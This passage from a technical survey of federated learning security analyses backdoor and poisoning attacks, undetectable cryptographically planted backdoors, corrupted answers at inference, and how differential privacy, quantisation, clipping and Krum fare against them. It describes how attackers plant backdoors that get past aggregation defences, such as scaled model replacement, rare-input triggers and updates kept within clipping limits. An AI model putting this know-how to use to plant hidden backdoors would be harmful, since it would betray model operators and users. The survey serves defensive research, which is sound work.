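The theorem requires $\rho$ to be positive, so the inputs to the altered layer must be linearly independent. This is possible only if the layer takes at least as many values as there are clean and backdoor examples combined. The last layer of the network that Wang and colleagues used for small images takes 512 values, but the standard training set contains 50,000 images, so the condition is stricter than "mild" suggests. The theorem also covers only the clean examples on its list, so other images might reveal the change. An approximate version may well hold for ordinary networks.

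The independence condition guarantees a backdoor even without adversarial examples, because it lets the attacker choose any output for each listed input. The attacker can therefore give a backdoor input the layer output of a clean image from the desired class. Adversarial examples add a limit on how much the weights have to change.

The contrapositive is that if no weights within a distance $B$ of the current weights create a backdoor at a particular input, then no change smaller than $B\rho$ can turn that input into an adversarial example. With $B=0.1$ and $\rho=2$, the input is safe against changes smaller than 0.2. Proving that a model has no backdoored neighbours would also prove some robustness to altered inputs, which was still an open problem for deep networks when Wang and colleagues wrote. They concluded that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial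 examples.

That conclusion is too broad if it refers to every way of preventing a backdoor. The theorem shows that a bad model exists nearby, not that an attacker can make training produce it. A hospital that trains alone on data it has checked may end up with a model that has many adversarial examples and is close to backdoored models, but has no backdoor itself.

Federated defences can slow an attacker's progress towards such a model. Suppose a backdoored model lies 0.25 from the current one, ten equally weighted clients take part in each round, and the server clips every update to length 2. One hostile client can move the average by at most 0.2 per round, so the attack needs at least two rounds. If the server clips to 0.1, the attack needs at least 25, and the honest clients may undo part of the change each round. The theorem doesn't account for these limits or the honest clients' updates,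 so it cannot show that clipping or robust aggregation fails.

The theorem also does not show that adversarial training prevents backdoors. The independence condition alone rules out the converse, that a model without adversarial examples has no backdoored neighbours. Earlier experiments described in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) found that hardening models against some adversarial attacks may make them more vulnerable to backdoors. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggests that researchers may need to develop the two kinds of defence together, which is sensible advice even though neither can replace the other.

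### Why searching for a backdoor may fail

A server that cannot prevent backdoors might try to find them before releasing the model. Wang and colleagues give two results about how difficult this can be. In both, the defender compares the network with a function that gives the correct answers.

The first result is that checking whether the two agree on every input is NP-hard, so a fast method that always worked would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof converts a logical formula into a network. Each clause of the formula contributes 1 if the input satisfies it, and the network outputs

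$$\max(0,\ \text{clauses satisfied} - \text{clauses in total} + 1)$$

With three clauses, the network outputs 1 for an input that satisfies all three and 0 for one that satisfies only two. Deciding whether this network ever differs from one that always outputs 0 therefore means deciding whether the formula has a solution. However, NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and the backdoors that real attackers plant may be much easier to find.

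The second result concerns searches that follow gradients. Wang and colleagues construct two functions that both equal zero outside one region, which is meant to be small, so a search that starts elsewhere has no slope to follow. Their proof defines the region as the inputs whose values average more than one half. Half of the uniformly random inputs they consider meet that condition, so the region is not small. Raising the threshold to three quarters repairs the argument. With 100 values per input, the chance of starting inside the region is then below four in a million, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of values grows.

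*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves a stronger result under standard cryptographic assumptions. Whoever trains a model can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor that nobody can detect by querying the model. For some learning methods that use random features, even someone who inspects the weights and the training data cannot detect the backdoor. The attacker can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. This attacker controls the training process, so the result is more relevant to a hostile server than to one client among many.

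### Corrupting answers instead of inputs

When parties keep separate models and pool their predictions, an inference-time attacker can also change the answers. Dhasade and colleagues gave the first formal analysis of this problem. Each of $n$ clients has a model $h_i$ that returns a list of probabilities, one for each class. For any query, up to $f<n/2$ clients may return a false list. The set of possible answers is

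$$\Gamma_f(x) = \{(z_1,\dots,z_n) : z_i = h_i(x)\ \text{for at least } n-f \text{ clients}\}$$

where every $z_i$ must still be a valid list of probabilities. If $\psi$ is the rule that turns the answers into a decision, its robust risk is

$$\mathcal R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\psi)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in\Gamma_f(x)}\mathbf 1\{\psi(z)\neq y\}\Big]$$

This is the same worst case as before, with false answers in place of altered pixels. The hostile clients may differ from one query to the next, so the server cannot rely on a client's past behaviour. The definition does not cover someone who alters an X-ray before every hospital receives it, because this attack may change all $n$ answers without corrupting any client.

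Robust averaging, which limits the error of an average during training, is an obvious candidate for $\psi$, but a small error matters more at inference because it can reverse a decision. During training, a slightly wrong gradient still moves the model in roughly the right direction.

Dhasade and colleagues illustrate this with three clients and three classes. The clients return $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(1/2,\ 1/2-3\epsilon,\ 3\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Their average is $(1/2,\ 1/2-\epsilon,\ \epsilon)$, so the first class wins. If the rule returns $(1/2-\epsilon,\ 1/2,\ \epsilon)$ instead, the second class wins. With $\epsilon=0.01$, these two vectors are $(0.50,0.49,0.01)$ and $(0.49,0.50,0.01)$, which are only 0.014 apart, and a smaller $\epsilon$ brings them arbitrarily close.

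A robust rule can also fail outright. In the earlier example, three hospitals gave pneumonia probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the average missed the case once the second hospital reported 0 instead. The median misses it too, because it falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

### How clear a decision has to be

A decision is safe if the gap between the two most probable classes is large enough compared with the disagreement between the clients. Let $\bar h(x)$ be the average of all the honest answers, including those the attacker replaces. For each class, take the standard deviation of the clients' probabilities, and let $\sigma_x$ be the largest of these. Dhasade and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean makes the same decision as $\bar h(x)$, whatever the hostile clients send, if

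$$\text{gap} > 2\sigma_x\,\frac{\sqrt{\kappa n}+\sqrt f}{\sqrt{n-f}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the trimmed mean's robustness coefficient, defined earlier. The term $\sqrt{\kappa n}$ covers the distance between the trimmed mean and the average of the uncorrupted clients. The term $\sqrt f$ covers the distance between that average and $\bar h(x)$, since the attacker has removed up to $f$ honest answers. The factor of 2 appears because the leading class may lose this much while the runner-up gains as much.

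With 17 clients and 4 corrupted answers, $\kappa$ is 3.85, so $\sqrt{\kappa n}$ is 8.09, $\sqrt f$ is 2 and $\sqrt{n-f}$ is 3.61. The gap must therefore exceed about 5.6 times $\sigma_x$. With one corrupted answer, $\kappa$ is 0.43 and the gap must exceed about 1.85 times $\sigma_x$. If the top two classes have average probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, the gap is 0.35. When $\sigma_x$ is 0.05, four corrupted answers require a gap of 0.28, so the decision is safe against them. When $\sigma_x$ is 0.1, they require a gap of 0.56, and the proof covers only two corrupted answers, which require 0.29.

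Plain averaging also has a guarantee, because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. One false answer can reduce the gap by at most $2/n$, by replacing complete confidence in the leading class with complete confidence in the runner-up, so four false answers among 17 can reduce it by at most 0.47. The trimmed mean's bound is better only when $\sigma_x$ is below about 0.084, so it is most useful when the clients already agree closely.

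The theorem shows that the proportion of inputs on which an attacker can make the trimmed mean depart from the honest decision is at most the proportion that fail this condition. If the honest average is wrong on 15% of inputs and an attacker could change the decision on another 10%, the robust risk is at most 25%. Operators can estimate these proportions on clean test data, but they cannot check the condition during an attack because they do not see the honest answers that the attacker replaced.

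### A learned rule for combining answers

Dhasade and colleagues also propose training a neural network to combine the answers. The network's input is a table with one column of probabilities per client, and the attacker may alter up to $f$ columns. The altered table is a form of adversarial example, so adversarial training can be used as a defence.

The difficulty is the number of ways to choose the hostile clients. If their order mattered, there would be 57,120 ways to choose four of 17. The proposed network, a type called DeepSet, ignores order, which reduces the number to 2,380. It applies one small network $\rho$ to each client's answer, averages the results, and passes the average to a second small network $\mu$:

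$$\phi(z)=\mu\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\rho(z_i)\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is a function, not the singular value used earlier. For each batch of training examples, the algorithm tries 300 random choices of hostile clients and uses 50 gradient steps to find harmful answers for each choice. It then trains the network to give the correct label despite those answers. A trimmed mean replaces the average inside the formula only when the system is in use, which avoids the extra computation of trimming during training. Adversarial training still increases the training time for one set of images from about one minute to 86 minutes.

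Dhasade and colleagues tested the network with and without each defence to find out which ones helped. The data were small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 classes (CIFAR-100), and news articles sorted by topic (AG-News). Four of 17 clients were hostile. The table gives the lowest percentage accuracy under any of five attacks, as a mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Trimming at inference | Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
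|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 46.0 ± 3.9 | 47.4 ± 3.1 | 76.4 ± 1.9 |
| Yes | No | 47.0 ± 3.8 | 67.0 ± 0.7 | 76.7 ± 2.2 |
| No | Yes | 48.6 ± 6.7 | 65.1 ± 0.8 | 76.7 ± 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 51.4 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 0.8 | 77.5 ± 1.2 |

Only CIFAR-100 shows a large improvement, and either defence alone provides most of it. The gain on AG-News is smaller than the variation between runs. The CIFAR-100 figures are also doubtful, because they are identical to figures the paper gives elsewhere for data divided more evenly among the clients, and because one of the same five attacks reduces the full defence to 63.7% in the main comparison.

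These tests leave out PGD, though the main comparison includes it, because the adversarially trained networks had already been trained against it and would have had an unfair advantage. The next table shows the worst result over all six attacks, alongside the best result from plain averaging, the trimmed mean and two kinds of median.

| Dataset | Full defence, no attack | Best simple rule, worst attack | Full defence, worst attack |
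|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.5 ± 1.1 | 27.8 ± 4.7 | 48.2 ± 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.6 ± 0.4 | 44.9 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| AG-News | 86.2 ± 0.5 | 55.3 ± 7.5 | 77.5 ± 1.2 |

The learned rule is clearly better than the simple ones, but it still loses 22 points on CIFAR-10, 30 on CIFAR-100 and almost 9 on AG-News, so it is not sufficient at a tolerance of 5 points. With three hostile clients instead of four, the worst results rise to 53.9%, 59.5% and 81.9%. When the data are less even, the CIFAR-100 result with four hostile clients falls to 38.6%.

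The true worst-case accuracy may be even lower. On AG-News, PGD reduced the full defence's accuracy only to 83.2%, while a much simpler attack, in which every hostile client reports complete confidence in the class least like the group's current choice, reduced it to 77.5%. PGD could have produced those same answers but did not find them, even with up to three times as many steps. Training against PGD may have made its search less effective without removing all the harmful answers.

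## An experiment that sets the same defences against both attackers

The proofs so far mostly cover one defence and one kind of attacker at a time. In *Can collaborative learning be private, robust and scalable?*, Usynin and colleagues combined DP-SGD, quantisation and adversarial training and tested them against attackers during and after training. The study is small and dates from 2022, so its accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. Its comparison of attackers is still useful because the same defence helped greatly against one and failed badly against another.

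### Two clients and three attackers

In an experiment by Usynin and colleagues, two clients, one of them hostile, trained an image classifier by federated averaging. The tasks were classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and detecting pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. The researchers trained two standard networks, ResNet-9 and the larger ResNet-18, each with ordinary gradient descent and with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon$ of 1.7, 3.4 and 7.0. They then converted the trained models to 8-bit precision.

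Three methods generated the altered images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one gradient step, PGD takes ten, and the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that moves an image across a decision boundary. By default, each pixel could change by up to 8/255, four times the more usual 2/255, to represent a worst case. Results are averages over ten repetitions of each attack. Repeating an attack is a weaker check than retraining the model, because the noise in DP-SGD produces a different model in each training run.

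The adversarial training defence used the altered images with their correct labels. To poison the training data, the train-time attacker instead labelled them with a model's predictions, so an altered image of a cat that the model mistook for a dog could be labelled as a dog. In both cases, the altered images made up 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the training data.

| Attacker | What it changes | What it knows |
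|---|---|---|
| Train-time | Part of the training data | The shared model during training |
| Full white-box, at inference | Images given to the finished model | That model's parameters |
| Transfer, at inference | Images given to a similar model deployed elsewhere | The parameters of the model it helped to train |

A hostile hospital that attacks its own federation after training has full white-box access. If it uses its copy of the model to attack another federation's model with the same architecture, that is a transfer attack, which Usynin and colleagues also call a partial white-box attack.

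### What each defence achieved

Poisoned data seriously damaged the non-private models on both tasks. DP-SGD greatly reduced the damage, even when the attacker controlled 40% of the training data. Usynin and colleagues attribute this to the reduced influence of outliers. Suppose six clean images each pull a parameter by +1 and four poisoned images each pull it by −5. The total is −14, so the parameter moves in the attacker's direction. If clipping limits every pull to 1, the total is +2 and the parameter moves in the direction set by the clean images, though more slowly than it would without the attack.

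DP-SGD was much less reliable against transfer attacks. It usually changed robust accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points at any of the three privacy levels. But when the attacker prepared its images on one DP model and used them against another with the same architecture, in some cases almost every attack succeeded. Images prepared on a non-private model did not reach this success rate. A hospital that publishes a DP model may therefore protect its patients' records while helping attackers fool other hospitals' DP models.

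Quantisation had nearly the opposite pattern. It improved robust accuracy under transfer attacks by up to 5 points for smaller models and up to 20 for larger ones, though it helped DP models less than non-private ones. It made no significant difference against an insider with full access.

Adversarial training improved robustness in every setting, although it reduced ResNet-18's overall accuracy by up to 13 points. The reduction was much smaller when adversarial training was combined with DP-SGD. PGD was the best way to generate the training examples in the private setting, but with 40% adversarial data, training was up to eight times slower with PGD than with FGSM. FAB made training 20 times slower and reduced accuracy to 20%. Using 20% adversarial data usually gave the best robustness.

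| Defence | Against poisoned training data | Against full white-box attacks | Against transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Large reduction in damage | Recommended together with adversarial training | No reliable gain; sometimes near-total failure |
| 8-bit quantisation | Compatible with the other defences | Little effect | Gain of up to 20 points |
| Adversarial training | Recommended together with DP-SGD | Improvement | Improvement |

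Adversarial training weakens privacy in a way that this table does not show. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes tests by Song and colleagues in which all six adversarial defences made it easier to discover whether a record was in the training data. Adding DP-SGD can limit this leak, but the privacy calculation must include the adversarial copies. If a patient's image and its adversarial copy count as two separate records, removing the image changes both, and the patient's $\varepsilon$ rises from 1.7 to 3.4.

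### Whether the protection was sufficient

Usynin and colleagues qualify their claim of "sufficient protection" against utility-oriented adversaries by conceding that DP models are "very sensitive to the threat model" and that this prevents an overall conclusion about DP's effectiveness. The concession fits their results better than the claim does, because "utility-oriented adversaries" covers all three attackers and DP-SGD clearly did not protect against one of them.

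The claim also fails in some settings under the earlier definition of sufficiency, which counts the accuracy lost to the defence itself. If the tolerance is 5 points, a ResNet-18 that loses 13 points to adversarial training fails before anyone attacks it. A hospital might accept a larger loss in return for robustness, but it would have to choose that tolerance first.

Low accuracy also makes the models difficult to compare. If an attack reduces a non-private model's accuracy from 90% to 60% and a DP model's from 60% to 55%, the DP model loses only 5 points but is still less accurate under attack than the non-private model. Usynin and colleagues attribute the poor results of DP-SGD under transfer attacks mainly to its significantly lower accuracy after training.

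Accuracy also affected the poisoning attack. The attacker took its labels from model predictions, so lower accuracy could make the poison less effective. Usynin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the causes hard to separate. Some of DP-SGD's apparent success during training may therefore come from a weaker attack. A fairer test would use the same poisoned images and labels against every model.

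### Twenty thousand images and seven records

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an attacker with 40% of them controls 20,000. If the two clients held equal shares, that is 80% of the hostile client's images.

DP's formal guarantee covers far fewer than 20,000 poisoned images. At the $\delta$ used for CIFAR-10, the standard group bound from earlier fails at seven poisoned records for $\varepsilon = 1.7$, at four for $\varepsilon = 3.4$ and at three for $\varepsilon = 7$. The protection against 20,000 images is therefore an experimental result for the attacks tested. A different set of 20,000 images might do much more damage without violating the privacy guarantee.

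In the clipping example, DP-SGD helped because the poisoned images produced unusually large gradients. An attacker who knows about clipping can choose images whose gradients stay within the limit and all point in the same direction. Usynin and colleagues did not test this kind of adaptive attacker.

Methods designed to certify robustness still cover far fewer records. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* extends its certificate for poisoned data and altered inputs to deep partition aggregation, which divides the data into $N$ parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. If $R$ poisoned records can change at most $R$ of these models, and $\delta_b$ describes the protection from noise at inference, the combined profile is

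$$\delta_c(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \Big(1-\frac{R}{N}\Big)\delta_b(\varepsilon)$$

With 100 parts, even a unanimous vote on an unaltered image is safe against at most 49 poisoned records, because 50 could produce a tie. Protecting against altered images as well lowers that limit.

### Gaps in the design

The server used plain averaging throughout. A robust rule would not have helped, because one of the two clients was hostile and no rule that uses only the updates can be robust when half the clients may be hostile. A test of robust aggregation would need at least three clients, and preferably many more. Results from two clients are also weak evidence about federations of phones.

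Usynin and colleagues call their subject "model poisoning", but their train-time attacker changes training images, which this report calls data poisoning. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if a client bypassed DP-SGD and sent manipulated updates. They also use "poisoning" for some attacks on finished models. One caption describes a transfer attack on models with adversarial training, but ends with the conclusion that DP stops a train-time attacker with 40% of the data. A reader could easily mistake the share of adversarial data used as a defence for the share an attacker controls.

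The paper's statements about transfer attacks are also hard to reconcile. DP-SGD generally changes robustness by less than 2 points, yet the discussion calls it detrimental. In another comparison, apparently on the X-rays, attack images prepared on a non-private model leave a DP model with 30% accuracy and a non-private one with 5%, a difference of 25 points in DP's favour. The choice of model used to prepare the images probably explains much of this difference, but the general claim of less than 2 points does not allow for it. Even 30% accuracy is too low to be useful in a pneumonia test, since guessing at random between sick and healthy would be right half the time.

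### Resistance or hidden gradients

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether DP makes models easier to fool. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020), Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets compared ordinary and DP models on handwritten digits. The ordinary model was 99.1% accurate and the DP model 96.5%. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 80.4% and 60.9% respectively, so the gap grew from under 3 points to almost 20. The DP model's decision boundaries were also about 15% closer to the images. On CIFAR-10, the two models' accuracy differed by 11 points before any attack, and Tursynbek and colleagues thought a direct comparison of accuracy under attack would be uninformative.

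DP models did even worse under some ordinary disturbances. Simulated fog reduced the accuracy of the ordinary digit model to 91.6% and that of the DP model to 27.0%. Nobody had optimised the fog to fool either model, so this is a problem of reliability as well as security.

However, some DP models with high clipping thresholds seemed unusually robust, and their accuracy stopped falling as the attack grew stronger. Tursynbek and colleagues suggested that noise in the gradients might help training find more robust solutions.

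*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) gives a less encouraging explanation, gradient masking. This happens when a model's gradients become useless for finding adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. PGD then fails because it has no useful gradient to follow. In several DP models, many gradients were zero and others were very large.

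To check for masking, Boenisch and colleagues used the boundary attack, which needs only the model's decisions. It starts from an image that the model misclassifies and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. They also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The table gives results for one of their two networks on digits, with the size of a change measured as its Euclidean length over all pixels.

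| Training | Boundary attack success, size 1 | Boundary attack success, size 2 | Change needed for the Carlini–Wagner attack always to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-private | 19.1% | 83.2% | 1.20 |
| DP, noise 1.3, clipping at 1 | 21.6% | 70.9% | 1.37 |
| DP, noise 1.3, clipping at 10 | 86.9% | 99.9% | 0.45 |
| DP, noise 2, clipping at 10 | 98.3% | 100.0% | 0.29 |
| DP, noise 3, clipping at 10 | 93.6% | 100.0% | 0.50 |

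PGD had stalled against the models in the last two rows, although they were among the easiest to fool. The model with clipping at 1 was about as robust as the non-private one, and slightly more robust in two of the three columns. DP-SGD scales its noise to the clipping threshold, so raising the threshold at the same noise setting adds noise without improving privacy.

Boenisch and colleagues check for seven signs of healthy gradients. Multi-step attacks should beat single-step ones, white-box attacks should beat black-box ones, and gradient-based attacks should beat gradient-free ones. More steps and larger permitted changes should both increase success, and unlimited changes should always succeed. A direct attack should also beat one transferred from a similar model. If a model fails any of these checks, the test may miss some of its weaknesses.

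The three attacks in the 2022 experiment all rely on gradients, so their successes are more informative than their failures, which could be due to gradient masking. Boenisch and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made on DP models with low clipping thresholds transferred better to other DP models than examples made on non-private models did. This supports Usynin and colleagues' warning about published DP models. The warning is among their best-supported findings, although both studies used small models.

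*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* misreports these results. It states that DP-SGD raised the success of membership inference, a privacy attack, from 19% to 95%. The figures from Boenisch and colleagues actually measure how often the boundary attack made a model misclassify digits, so they are not evidence that DP-SGD leaks training data.

### When clipping can help

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that earlier researchers used unsuitable training settings. They prove that a DP model can be more robust than an ordinary one in a simple case where training adjusts only the threshold between two classes.

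Suppose healthy patients' scores are centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and sick patients' scores are centred on +1 with a standard deviation of 0.8. With equal numbers of each, the most accurate threshold is about −0.50, which misclassifies 1.8% of patients. If an attacker can move every score by 0.3 towards the wrong side, the error rate rises to 11.2%. Moving the threshold to −0.29 raises the error rate without an attack to 2.7% but lowers the rate under attack to 6.4%.

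Ordinary training pushes the classifier's threshold towards −0.50 because the widely spread class produces larger gradients. A low clipping threshold limits every patient's gradient to the same size, so training can settle at a more robust value. Bu and Zhang's explanation does not involve noise. The benefit comes from clipping, and it depends on how the classes differ.

They then tested larger networks on CIFAR-10. The networks had already learned general image features from public data, and private training adjusted only the last layer. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD, with $\varepsilon = 2$ for the DP models.

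| Model | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-private, tuned for accuracy | 94.6 | 59.6 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Non-private, tuned for robustness | 94.3 | 79.8 | 53.6 | 8.1 |
| Non-private, adversarial training | 93.4 | 89.1 | 83.1 | 67.0 |
| DP, tuned for accuracy | 92.9 | 33.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| DP, tuned for robustness | 89.7 | 81.1 | 68.9 | 39.6 |
| DP, adversarial training | 90.5 | 83.8 | 75.6 | 53.6 |

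The two DP models without adversarial training have the same formal privacy guarantee and differ only in learning rate and clipping threshold. Yet at a perturbation size of 4/255, one is right more than two thirds of the time and the other is almost always wrong. General conclusions from the 2022 experiment are therefore risky, because it compared levels of $\varepsilon$ rather than these settings. PGD was also a slightly stronger attack than FGSM against the robust models, which is one sign that their gradients aren't masked. But Bu and Zhang used only gradient-based attacks, so masking remains possible.

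Bu and Zhang's results can also be used to check the claim of sufficient protection. Usynin and colleagues recommend combining DP-SGD with adversarial training. Under attacks of the size they use, 8/255, a model trained this way is 41 points less accurate than the undefended model is without an attack. The comparison is imperfect because Bu and Zhang trained against changes of only 2/255, but the loss is far greater than a tolerance of 5 points.

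The benefit of careful tuning may not extend to training a whole network. Bu and Zhang trained every layer of a ResNet-18 on photographs of faces and got about 1% accuracy at 2/255 with or without DP, but they had not searched thoroughly for robust settings in that test.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, give a theoretical reason for concern. They study a small network with $m$ filters for each class. Let $T$ be the number of training steps, $C$ the clipping threshold, $\sigma_n$ the size of the privacy noise, $\sigma_0$ the size of the random starting weights and $d$ the number of values in each part of an image. If an attacker can change every value by up to $\zeta$, the upper bound on the loss grows by a term of order

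$$\left(\frac{TC}{m}+\frac{\sqrt{Td}\,\sigma_n}{m}+\sqrt d\,\sigma_0\right)\zeta d$$

The middle part comes from the noise, which makes the weights drift and grow during training. Larger weights turn a small change in the image into a larger change in the output. This is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that the actual loss grows with the noise.

In Xu and Chen's experiment at $\varepsilon = 3$, a CIFAR-10 model was 58% accurate on ordinary images and 3% accurate under PGD at 4/255. The best DP model without adversarial training in the table above was 69% accurate at the same attack size. Public pre-training and training only the last layer are the most likely reasons for the difference. Xu and Chen report no non-private model for comparison, and ordinary networks can do just as badly, so DP may not be the main cause of the 3% result.

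Privacy defences other than DP may also conflict with robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) finds that models that leak less training data are also less robust to adversarial examples. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same pattern across more defences against model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a trained model, and the pattern became clearer when the attacks adapted to each defence. Both results make a general conflict between privacy and robustness more plausible, but neither shows that DP must reduce robustness.

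### Later evidence on quantisation

Quantisation can remove a small change or enlarge it. With a scale of 0.02, the values 0.132 and 0.148 both become 0.14, so a change of 0.016 disappears. But 0.129 and 0.131 become 0.12 and 0.14, so a change of 0.002 grows tenfold. Which effect dominates depends on the model and the attack. Storing the image itself in 8 bits cannot remove a change of 8/255, because the change moves a pixel by eight levels.

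The early evidence was mixed. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) found that conventional quantisation made networks more vulnerable because errors grew from layer to layer. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found that quantisation itself offered little protection, but that attacks transferred very poorly between models of different precision. It also traced severe gradient masking to the rounding of intermediate values. A rounded function is flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

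*RobustMQ* (2023) reports that quantised models resist adversarial examples better than full-precision ones, especially at lower precision, but cope worse with natural disturbances. A review, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), found that quantisation alone sometimes improved robustness and sometimes reduced it, while quantisation combined with adversarial training mostly improved it. In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024), two gradient-based attacks barely affected quantised networks, but simple salt-and-pepper noise still harmed them. The paper attributes the apparent robustness to gradient masking.

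The gain against transfer attacks has some independent support. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) tested models small enough for microcontrollers, including one for CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples made on full-precision models transferred poorly to the 8-bit versions. Quantisation weakened small changes but could amplify larger ones. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cautions that earlier favourable results for 8-bit models came from existing attacks, none of which were designed for the hardware that runs these models.

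Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, found no such gain in models that interpret brain signals. They quantised trained models to 8 bits, as in the 2022 experiment, and measured how much of a direct attack's effect survived transfer:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{direct}}}$$

Each $A$ is an accuracy. One quantised model was 57.42% accurate without an attack, 22.57% under a direct attack and 22.78% under an attack transferred from the full-precision model. Its transfer efficiency was therefore 34.64/34.85, or 0.994. The full-precision model's accuracy under direct attack was similar, at 22.83%. Attacks on the quantised model transferred to the full-precision model with an efficiency of 0.997, and most predictions stayed the same on real low-power hardware. The result shows that an operator cannot expect quantisation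 in general to give the 20-point gain seen on X-rays, though it does not refute that gain, because these were small networks for a single kind of signal.

Results for other kinds of attack are no more reassuring. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested adversarial patches, which change a small part of an image without limiting how much each pixel changes. The patches transferred between architectures with success rates above 70%, even to 2-bit models. For language models that write code, *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) found the quantised version more robust in 52% of comparisons and less robust in 43%.

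Quantisation can also activate a backdoor planted during training, so an operator should test the quantised model as well as the original. An insider that expects the federation to deploy an 8-bit model can also quantise its own copy and keep only the doctored images that still work on it.

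## Experiments with attackers in training

Other researchers have gone beyond the two-client experiment of Usynin and colleagues by testing larger federations, manipulated updates and robust aggregation. Their results often seem to conflict, mostly because they gave their attackers different powers.

### Backdoors, clipping and rare inputs

A client that trains on backdoored data and sends the resulting update unaltered usually achieves little. Averaging cancels most of its contribution, and later training soon erases the rest. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) overcame this with model replacement, the scaled-up update described earlier. Their attacker controls a client's software as well as its data, so it can send any update. A single round of the attack gave the shared model high accuracy on the backdoor task, and the attack still worked well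 with less scaling than full replacement requires.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried participant-level differential privacy (DP) as a defence. The attack still succeeded when 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round were hostile. Settings strict enough to stop it also reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) replied that much simpler defences were enough. They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer, so each simulated client held one person's handwriting. The server clipped every update and, in some tests, also added noise. This combination is known as weak DP because the noise is too small to give a useful privacy guarantee. Both defences mitigated the backdoors without hurting overall performance, and neither required the server to compare individual updates.

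Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs the attacker was targeting, which earlier studies had not allowed. Training on these examples could undo part of the backdoor. Without defences, the attack's success depended largely on the share of hostile clients and the complexity of the targeted task.

Wang and colleagues, whose theorem links backdoors to adversarial examples, responded with backdoors triggered by inputs that honest clients rarely hold. One made an image classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 has many aeroplanes but none in that airline's colours, so training on honest clients' data did little to correct the error. Another made a digit classifier label a style of 7 found in old Swedish church records as a 1.

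Wang and colleagues tested an attacker that could only poison data and another that could send any update. The second attacker deliberately kept its updates within the server's clipping threshold, so it used many small updates instead of the large one used in model replacement. They report that the backdoors work when 0.5% to 1% of users are hostile.

In most tests of defences, one hostile client took part in every tenth round. With ten clients per round on CIFAR-10, one contribution in 100 was hostile, the average that random selection would give if two of the 200 clients were hostile. Attacking less often delayed the backdoor, but the model still learned it if training went on long enough. The models were already partly trained when the attacks began; the image classifier, for example, was 78% accurate.

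The attacker who could manipulate updates got past clipping, weak DP, Krum, MultiKrum and an approximate geometric median. Krum sometimes helped this attacker by discarding all the honest updates and keeping the backdoored one. The attacker who could only poison data was weaker. On CIFAR-10, its updates got past clipping and the geometric median, but Krum and MultiKrum rejected them because they were unusual. On tweets, this attacker also got past MultiKrum.

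| Study | Hostile clients can | Honest clients hold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Send any update, of any size | No correct examples of the target | One round can plant a backdoor |
| Sun and colleagues | Attack in varying numbers | Some correct examples of the target | Clipping and weak DP largely prevent it |
| Wang and colleagues | Poison data, or send any update that passes the clipping limit | Usually no examples of the rare target | Manipulated updates pass every defence tested; poisoned data often fail against Krum |

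Wang and colleagues therefore widened the class of attacks without refuting the earlier result under its own threat model. Their tests support this reading, since the backdoor weakened as honest clients received more of the rare images with correct labels, though it remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of those images.

Wang and colleagues also found that enough noise stops the backdoor but lowers accuracy overall, and most of all on the rare aeroplanes. Krum had a similar drawback. When the researchers gave correctly labelled Southwest images to ten honest clients, Krum never selected an update from any of them. In another test, one honest client held 588 pictures of a different airline's planes. Krum excluded both the attacker and this client, and the finished model was poor at recognising that airline's planes. A hospital with unusual patients could lose its influence on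 the model in the same way.

### Differential privacy at the client and at the server

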